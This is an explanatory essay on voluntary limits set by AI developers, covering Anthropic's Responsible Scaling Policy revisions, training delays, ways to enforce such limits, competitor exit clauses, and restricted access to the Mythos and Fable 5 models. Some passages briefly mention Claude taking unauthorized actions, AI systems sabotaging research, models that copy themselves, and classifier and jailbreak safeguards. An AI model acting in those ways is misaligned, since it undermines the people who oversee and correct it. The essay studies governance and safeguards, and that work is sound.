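# Self-Imposed Limits on Access and Scaling by AI Developers, and Whether They Can Be Enforced

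## What a self-imposed limit is and what could make it bind

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also said that for 14 days after training each new leading model, it would not use that model for research on more capable ones. No law required either step. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented both as voluntary and said that no security incident had caused the delay.

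A self-imposed limit is a cap that a firm sets on its own conduct when no law requires it. AI developers have published many of them since 2023, usually in a frontier safety framework, a policy that links stated levels of model ability (capability thresholds) to safeguards or to a halt. Banks, securities firms, chemical makers, nuclear utilities and biologists set their own limits long before that. Much the same problems arise in each trade: restraint costs money, the firm that promises it often also judges whether it has kept the promise, and a competitor may gladly take the business it gives up. Whether a limit binds therefore depends largely on what exactly the firm has promised and who can penalize it for breaking that promise.

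### What developers train and release

A model such as Claude is a very large file of numbers, called model weights. Training sets these weights. Software repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from what the developer wants, and adjusts the weights slightly. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out long tasks.

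Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computers can run the model. Most leading developers therefore keep the weights to themselves and sell hosted access, where a customer sends a request over the internet and the developer's machines return an answer. The developer can log or block the request, close the account, or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

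The evaluation organisation METR points out in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that safeguards on a released model work only while the developer securely holds the weights. If someone stole the weights, the safeguards would fail just as they would if the developer published them. This is why security around the weights often appears alongside promises about release, and why Anthropic gave it as one of the two main reasons for its delay.

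### Limits on training, internal use, release and users

A developer can limit training by delaying a training run or capping its computing power. It can limit internal use, which is what its own staff and software agents may do with a finished model, in particular whether they may use it to build the next one. It can also keep a finished model off the market, release it only to some customers, or switch off certain abilities for most of them. Limits on training and on using a model to build its successor are scaling limits, because they slow the arrival of more capable models. Limits on release and on users are access limits. Withholding a model counts as one because it denies access to everyone outside the company.

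Anthropic used all of these in the autumn of 2026. Besides the training delay and the 14-day wait, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that by September both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun releasing some models to selected partners first.

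How enforceable a limit is depends heavily on which activity it covers, because people outside the company can see some activities and not others. Releases are public, and customers quickly notice which requests a hosted model refuses. Outsiders can't normally see training or internal use. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* recounts that when METR wanted to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, it had to work from the company's internal data and interviews with staff, at Anthropic's invitation. A developer that holds back a release can also keep using the model in its own research, so an access limit alone may not slow the next model at all. Amodei's call for risk assessments to cover internally used models addresses that gap.

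### The five parts of a limit

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, describes company policies of this kind as having two components: the developer defines in advance the conditions under which going on could be too dangerous, and it commits to act if those conditions arise. That is a fair description of how the policies work. To ask whether anyone could enforce one, it helps to cut finer. Take an invented developer, Firm A, which publishes the following rule. Before each release it will test the model on 200 hacking tasks. If the model solves more than 120 of them unaided, the firm will sell it only to vetted security companies until its safeguards have withstood 30 days of attack by outside testers. The chief executive decides whether the condition has arisen, and the firm may suspend the rule if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar safeguards.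 The parts are these:

- The quantity measured: the number of hacking tasks, out of 200, that the model solves unaided.
- The threshold: 120.
- The action due: sale to vetted security companies only, until the safeguards have withstood the 30 days.
- Who decides that it is due: the chief executive.
- The exit clause: the right to suspend the rule because of what a competitor does.

Firm A's rule is more precise than many real ones, but each part still leaves the firm some discretion. The number of tasks a model solves depends on how hard the testers try. METR warns that an evaluation can seriously underestimate a model's abilities unless testers make a dedicated effort to draw them out, for instance by retraining the model not to refuse. A firm that doesn't want to cross 120 can put little effort into testing and still report its count truthfully.

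Thresholds stated in words have a different weakness, which is that reasonable observers can disagree about what they mean. Pistillo reports this criticism of the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons in an early OpenAI framework, and cites British government guidance that asked for thresholds on which several observers with the same information would agree. A numerical threshold meets that standard more easily, but the number can still measure the wrong thing.

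One way around the problem is to measure something other than ability. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research to rules that block a model above a capability threshold until safety catches up. He thinks contested judgment calls about blocking a model are hard to avoid while the science of risk assessment is so weak. A computing cap would still require metering and inspection, which is a lot to ask, but disputes would at least be about a quantity that both sides know how to count.

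At Firm A, the person responsible for sales makes the decision. OpenAI's framework is similar. In the extracts that METR reproduces, it leaves the final decision on release to the company's leadership, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

The exit clause may matter most, and a firm that can revise its own commitment has one even if it is unwritten. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, lists companies' ability to revise voluntary commitments unilaterally among the weaknesses of such commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its own commitment to pause training when a model's abilities outran its safety controls, which it could do without breaching it. Firstpost reported that the company cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. A commitment that depends on rivals can be even weaker. Tech Trenches'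 *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, says Anthropic would never have had to keep an earlier pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, since at least one rival never would.

### Who can make a breach costly

An enforcement lever is anything that leaves a developer worse off if it breaks a limit. The candidates are reputation, staff, investors, customers, insurers, suppliers, an industry body, courts and regulators. The evidence that these work on AI developers is uneven, and for some there is hardly any.

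Reputation seems to act largely through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press. He is describing his own company's success. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that applicants may praise the practice to look like a good cultural fit, which would give rivals an inflated idea of how much it matters.

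Staff can also act together. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter in 2026 that asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if needed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours and that some people in the industry credited it with the training pauses that followed. Their view is an impression, and the letter is a poor test of whether employees can influence their company's leaders, because the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

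Investors could punish restraint as easily as a breach. When OpenAI, then privately held, kept a large training run on hold and added costly monitoring, Heath (2026) remarked that a listed company doing the same could expect a strong market reaction. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares were first listed, and they rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI. But Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of the delay.

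Insurers can act more directly, by charging a careless firm more or refusing to cover it. They will do so only if the firm would otherwise have to pay for the harm it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little sign that the major developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay the damages a court might award. It is less optimistic about liability, because when many AI agents together cause a harm, nobody may be able to show whose system caused it. A developer that does not expect to pay damages has little reason to buy insurance. Customers and suppliers could use contracts. A hospital might buy only from developers that keep a stated limit, and a data-centre owner might rent capacity only to those developers. Both would have to care enough about the limit to give up some business.

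An industry body can expel a member that breaks a limit, but the closest evidence on whether this makes limits bind is indirect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023 and found that high scorers tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Membership may have improved their conduct, or careful companies may have been more likely to join.

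To enforce a self-imposed limit, a court needs grounds such as a contract, a statute, an injured party or a false statement. Tech Trenches, though scornful, accepts that Anthropic moved its training date, because the company also disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. If a statute allows it, regulators can go further and penalize a developer for breaking the promise itself. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

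### Keeping a limit and being held to it

A firm keeps a limit when it stays within it, for whatever reason. A limit is enforceable when someone outside the firm can discover a breach and penalize the firm for it. Either often happens without the other. Drivers break speed limits that the police can enforce, and many people keep private resolutions that nobody could hold them to.

As far as anyone knows, Anthropic is keeping to its delay, but that doesn't mean anyone could enforce it. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough to end the wait. The first objection may be too strong. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, independent assessors inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee, who could presumably find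 out when a training run began. According to thezvi, though, the access has so far fallen short of what the companies promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The second objection stands, since an evaluator who sees a breach still cannot stop it or fine anybody for it. Amodei himself writes, in a line thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

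### When keeping a limit pays

Economists treat law-breaking as a comparison of costs, and the same comparison works for a promise. A firm keeps a limit when

*C* < *p* × *S* + *B*

Here *C* is the cost of keeping the limit, *p* is the chance that somebody detects a breach, and *S* is the sanction that follows detection (the firm's total loss from all the levers). *B* is the firm's own gain from restraint, such as easier recruitment or a lower risk of a disaster with its own product.

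Suppose, using invented figures, that Firm A's rule requires it to hold a model back for six weeks, at a cost of $300 million in sales. A breach has a 20% chance of being detected and would cost the firm $500 million if it were. Restraint itself is worth $150 million to the firm. Keeping the promise is therefore worth 0.2 × 500 + 150, or $250 million, which is less than the $300 million it costs, so Firm A breaks it. If the firm admits an embedded evaluator who raises the chance of detection to 40%, keeping the promise is worth $350 million, and the firm keeps it even though the penalty is the same. The firm breaks even at a 30% chance of detection.

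This calculation is crude because it assumes that a sanction always follows detection and treats the firm as a single decision-maker. In practice, a safety team and a sales team may disagree about every term. The calculation also leaves out the firm's cheaper option of rewriting the rule instead of breaching it. If Firm A can rewrite the rule openly and lose only $50 million from bad publicity, restraint is worth at most 150 + 50 = $200 million to it, and better detection makes no difference.

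An outsider is a firm that does not accept the limit and can take the business given up by those that do. Suppose Firm B sells a similar model throughout Firm A's six weeks, and some of the customers it wins never return to Firm A. Firm A's cost of restraint rises from $300 million to, say, $500 million. The evaluator's 40% chance of detection is then too low, and it would have to reach 70%. If the cost passed $650 million, even certain detection would not be enough, and only a heavier sanction or a larger private gain could make Firm A keep the limit. The private gain may well shrink too, because part of it came from avoiding an accident that would hurt the whole industry, and Firm B can now cause that accident by itself.

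Real developers describe their position in similar terms. Heath reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors, which a competitor can avoid by monitoring less. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it argued that if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

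Amodei answers that competition can raise *B* as well as *C*. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company that wins recruits and customers by being careful gives its rivals a reason to be careful too. He concedes that the effect is stronger for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi builds on that concession, arguing that rivals end up joining both the race for safety and the race for capability. The incentive condition faces a further problem, because a developer that restrained itself long enough to lose its lead would, on Amodei's own account, also lose some of its influence over the others.

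## Promises to stop at a capability threshold, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The promise is unusually easy to trace because Anthropic logs its changes, usually with reasons, and the log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers all nine versions. Over these revisions, Anthropic took on more duties to publish and to accept outside review, and it narrowed its duty to stop.

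### The original pause and who could change it

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's own wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was less direct. The company wrote that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures.

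The pause would last only until the safeguards were ready, so a company that built them quickly enough might never have to stop. Anthropic calls the resulting pressure on its staff to build safeguards quickly a "forcing function", and now counts it among the policy's successes.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in choosing Anthropic's directors. The 2023 version had much the same arrangement. The trust can object to a change but cannot block it. Anthropic need only publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

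The policy also allowed exceptions from the start. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024 it could loosen them in much more ordinary circumstances, if a rival had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

### Revisions before the rewrite

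Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards but changed its triggers. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it had concluded that the level first chosen did not warrant the stricter safeguards. It also dropped tests fixed in advance and required its staff to argue affirmatively that a model was far enough from a threshold. But it tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research.

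Anthropic released that version with a review of its first year under the policy. Its log of policy updates lists four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety buffer the policy required, a sixfold margin of further scaling.

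None of these was serious, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them. But part of its remedy for the late evaluations was to lengthen the interval from three months to six. Anthropic itself had set the deadline, found that it had missed it, judged that the miss posed minimal risk, and extended it. Each step may have been reasonable, but an outsider would still have wanted someone else to take at least one of them.

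The timing of the 14 May 2025 revision makes it harder to excuse. The ASL-3 Security Standard sets out which thieves a developer must be able to stop from taking its model weights. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government, from this requirement. The revision, version 2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

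Anthropic reasoned that the exclusion barely affected the danger in question. The biological threat it had in mind came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through users getting around the model's safeguards than through staff stealing the weights. For automated research, its concern was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not depend on stolen weights.

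That argument may well be right, but it applied equally on 31 March 2025, when Anthropic issued version 2.1 without changing the insider rule. The approaching deadline may have made people read the standard more closely, or they may have found that they couldn't meet it, and outsiders can't tell which.

### How version 3.0 replaced the stop

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which removed the commitment to stop unilaterally.

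In its place, Anthropic separated what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, for example, a developer that reaches the threshold for automated research should be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic aspires to these standards but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

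Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for its own conduct, and grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) as all the outside hunters it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the target and ran the comparison itself. It also states that roadmap goals "are not hard commitments".

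Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals already impose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve it. The trust therefore has a veto when a company would be most tempted to excuse itself.

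Anthropic's remaining duty to stop appears in an appendix about competitors. It applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, in this case until its own safeguards match theirs.

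Anthropic's promise to delay does not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which fairly describes the race Anthropic thinks it is in, or soon will be. In that case it says only that it would "strongly consider pausing", a sentence it added after readers asked whether version 3.0 still left it free to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason, which it gave for dropping the pause in February, is that a careful developer that stops alone hands the lead to careless ones. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic is more tentative, conceding that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" and presenting the change as preparation. So Anthropic abandoned the promise before any pause had lost it customers, because it expected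 that one might.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also acknowledged that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

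In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment. In a follow-up, he adds that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and advises them to treat the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic says its recommendations for the industry are what it would take to keep risk low. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi cites, would conclude that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has largely failed if the company falls short of those recommendations even while it leads.

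Karnofsky is right about the text, and thezvi is right about its effect. The promise was conditional, and anyone who read all of it, including the escape clause in the small print, had fair warning. But the company also gained something from people reading the promise as unconditional, because a recruit choosing between employers will be more impressed by "we will stop" than by "we will stop unless our competitors don't".

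The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* accepts much of Anthropic's argument about rivals but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if even a company that built its identity on restraint cannot sustain a unilateral stop, then no such stop should ultimately determine whether a dangerous model goes ahead. It concedes that fixed thresholds may be too brittle for a technology whose abilities appear unevenly, and that outside overseers may not yet be competent to hold the power to stop a developer.

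### The first test of the new terms

The automated-research threshold arrived within nine months. Under the current policy, it is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, research automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring even faster acceleration.

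Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate raises the yearly factor to 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July wording specified that steady progress would not count as crossing it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR, an outside reviewer, assessed Anthropic's models as they stood one week later, on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

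*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's estimate that recent progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to establish whether progress has passed a threshold set at twice the earlier pace. Readers also could not check the estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings on which METR's conclusions most depended. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that "we redacted a lot". He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster.

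Five days after METR's review, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

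Anthropic declared the threshold met even after the July rewording, which counts against the suspicion that it redefines every threshold out of reach. But the declaration had far less effect than it might have had a year earlier. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined somewhat differently, and reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to have specified safeguards in place and to stop if it did not. Under version 3.4, the company must do the security, monitoring and review work it has planned for this stage, but must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Such evidence would be hard to find, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

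Scripps News reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models by the end of November, though the pause was voluntary. Amodei still calls pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He hopes to formalise the company's recent voluntary steps over time. That may begin soon, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap schedules a policy framework on the speed of research, separate from the safeguards on any one model.

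### Exit clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's large rivals had included provisions about competitors in their frameworks well before February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels and requires sufficient safeguards before release for "High" models, and even during development for "Critical" ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The table lists the conditions that would release each developer from its own requirements.

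| Framework | What releases the developer | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | An admission of the overall risk, and a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It no longer believes it has a significant lead | Its planned safeguards and regular Risk Reports |
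| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirmation that this has happened, a public statement, no meaningful increase in overall risk, and safeguards stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | No specific conditions |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these on paper. Its requirements stay in force unless the company can show that a specific rival has taken a specific action, and even then OpenAI must remain more careful than that rival. The clause also requires OpenAI to publicly disclose any use of this exception. By contrast, Anthropic's current text imposes a duty to delay only once the company has clear evidence that it is ahead, so the duty does not apply when the evidence is unclear.

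Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest. It wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones, without specifying how many others or how similar. It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer has them. That is true of protecting weights, since a thief will go to the least protected lab, but less true of testing one's own model before release.

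The conditions in the right-hand column stop mattering if OpenAI or Google DeepMind amends its framework, as Anthropic did.

### What the compliance studies measured

In July 2023, at the White House's request, seven developers made eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies had joined by the following summer. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting on what the models could do, but none was a promise to stop.

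A study by Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept those commitments, using a detailed rubric and only what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score the same as one with no security. The study therefore measured whether outsiders could tell that a promise had been kept, and they mostly couldn't for weight protection, the most sensitive promise.

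At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more developers joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a rough measure of their progress. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published a policy. Nine of those policies had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

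The wording behind those counts varies widely. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated, while xAI listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR counted which elements the policies contained, so its figures cannot show whether any company would stop. One of the eight development clauses was Anthropic's, which the company removed two months later. Anthropic's statement that it cannot commit unilaterally to the standards it thinks necessary is also hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul.

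### Can a promise that its author may revise be a limit?

A sceptic could object to all these frameworks that a rule does not limit a firm if the firm rewrites it as soon as following it would require a sacrifice. The episodes of May 2025 and February 2026 both fit this objection. In each, Anthropic loosened a requirement shortly before it might have had to meet it, or soon after saying that it was getting close to that point.

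Other evidence suggests that the promises had some effect. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards, which include tighter control over its weights and software that screens conversations for help with biological or chemical weapons. It has kept them through every later version, although they cost money and irritated some customers. GovAI adds that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

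The inequality used earlier can explain both halves of this record once it includes *R*, the firm's loss from openly rewriting its rule. Since a firm will take the cheaper way out, it keeps the limit only when

*C* < min(*p* × *S*, *R*) + *B*

A promise that a developer can revise therefore limits it only until the burden of keeping the promise grows too great. Anthropic apparently found the burden of screening software acceptable, but an open-ended halt while rivals carried on was far more than it would accept. The sceptic is right about the halt, the part people outside the company cared about most.

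Anthropic's defenders reply that a promise it could not revise would have been worse, and they have good examples. The 2023 policy would have imposed strict safeguards on models that could copy themselves, at a level of ability that the company later decided did not warrant them. It also called for a safety buffer that nobody knew how to measure. Anthropic has had to reword its threshold for automated research repeatedly because, it admits, the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that could never revise its first policy would have spent effort on the wrong dangers. But Anthropic both makes the corrections and profits when they loosen its commitments, and it is hard to tell an honest correction from a self-serving one.

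They can also say that developers would have ignored an unrevisable promise once it became too burdensome. That may be true, but an open breach is easier to punish than an amendment, because everyone can see it and a law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks can apply to it.

Anthropic's conduct since February gives the defence some further support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the dropped pause among his complaints against the company. Amodei answered by citing costly choices it had made anyway, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced several of the choices. If Amodei is right, *B* is large at Anthropic and the company will often restrain itself without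 a rule. That would be good news about the company under its present management, but it would be little help to anyone who needs to know what the company will do under pressure.

A developer could keep its rules revisable by letting itself tighten them at once but making any loosening wait 90 days. Had Anthropic done so, the insider exclusion of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August, and the company would have had to meet the old standard for Claude Opus 4 or delay its release. The same delay would not have saved the promise to stop unilaterally, which would have lapsed on 25 May 2026, more than five months before the company declared the threshold met. Someone other than management and the board would have needed the power to refuse that change. The Long-Term Benefit Trust already has such a power over the choice of outside reviewers and over some Risk Reports, but it is only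 consulted on changes to the policy itself. Even with a veto, it might have agreed to version 3.0, since the argument about rivals persuaded many people who had nothing to gain from it.

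## Limits on who may use Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after removing its promise to stop, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. It had concluded that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it gave access to about 50 organisations that could use it to fix their own software. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version, because it worried about misuse of the full model. By the autumn of 2026, both companies were varying which of a model's abilities they switched on for different customers.

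### How a developer restricts a hosted model

A developer can decide account by account what a hosted model will do. The simplest method, a list of approved organisations, works for 50 customers but not for 50,000. Developers therefore also run programmes that take applications from strangers and screen them, much as companies that make DNA to order screen their buyers. OpenAI opened one for security specialists in February 2026. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), an AI-written news report, describes it as putting the company's strongest security abilities behind identity checks. These checks probably deter some misuse because they establish who is asking, but they can't establish what that person will do with the answer.

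Everyone else gets the model with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and replies and block the ones that look dangerous. Dangerous requests are hard to identify in security work, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw asks much the same question as an attacker who wants to exploit it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic handles this with a "safety margin", setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

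Fable 5's safeguards mostly affect honest users. When classifiers block a request to Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions. If the true figure is 5% and an illustrative one session in 10,000 is malicious, at least 499 of every 500 interrupted sessions are harmless. The safeguards may still be worthwhile, because harmless users get only a somewhat worse answer and the malicious user might have attacked a hospital.

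The developer also has to monitor its customers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. It admits that this causes real problems with business customers, some of whom had bought access on the understanding that Anthropic would store nothing.

### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides the company: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

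The case for restricting the model rested on the software flaws it had already found and its ability to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that these included some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it had not put on general sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

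Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for building powerful models. The partners' work gives the evidence some support. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months, though Anthropic published this count too.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

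This expansion caused trouble with the US government. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later informed it of about 50 additions. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked it to. Anthropic and the government thus disagreed about whom to trust even when there were only a couple of hundred customers. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

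### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). The distillation safeguard protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

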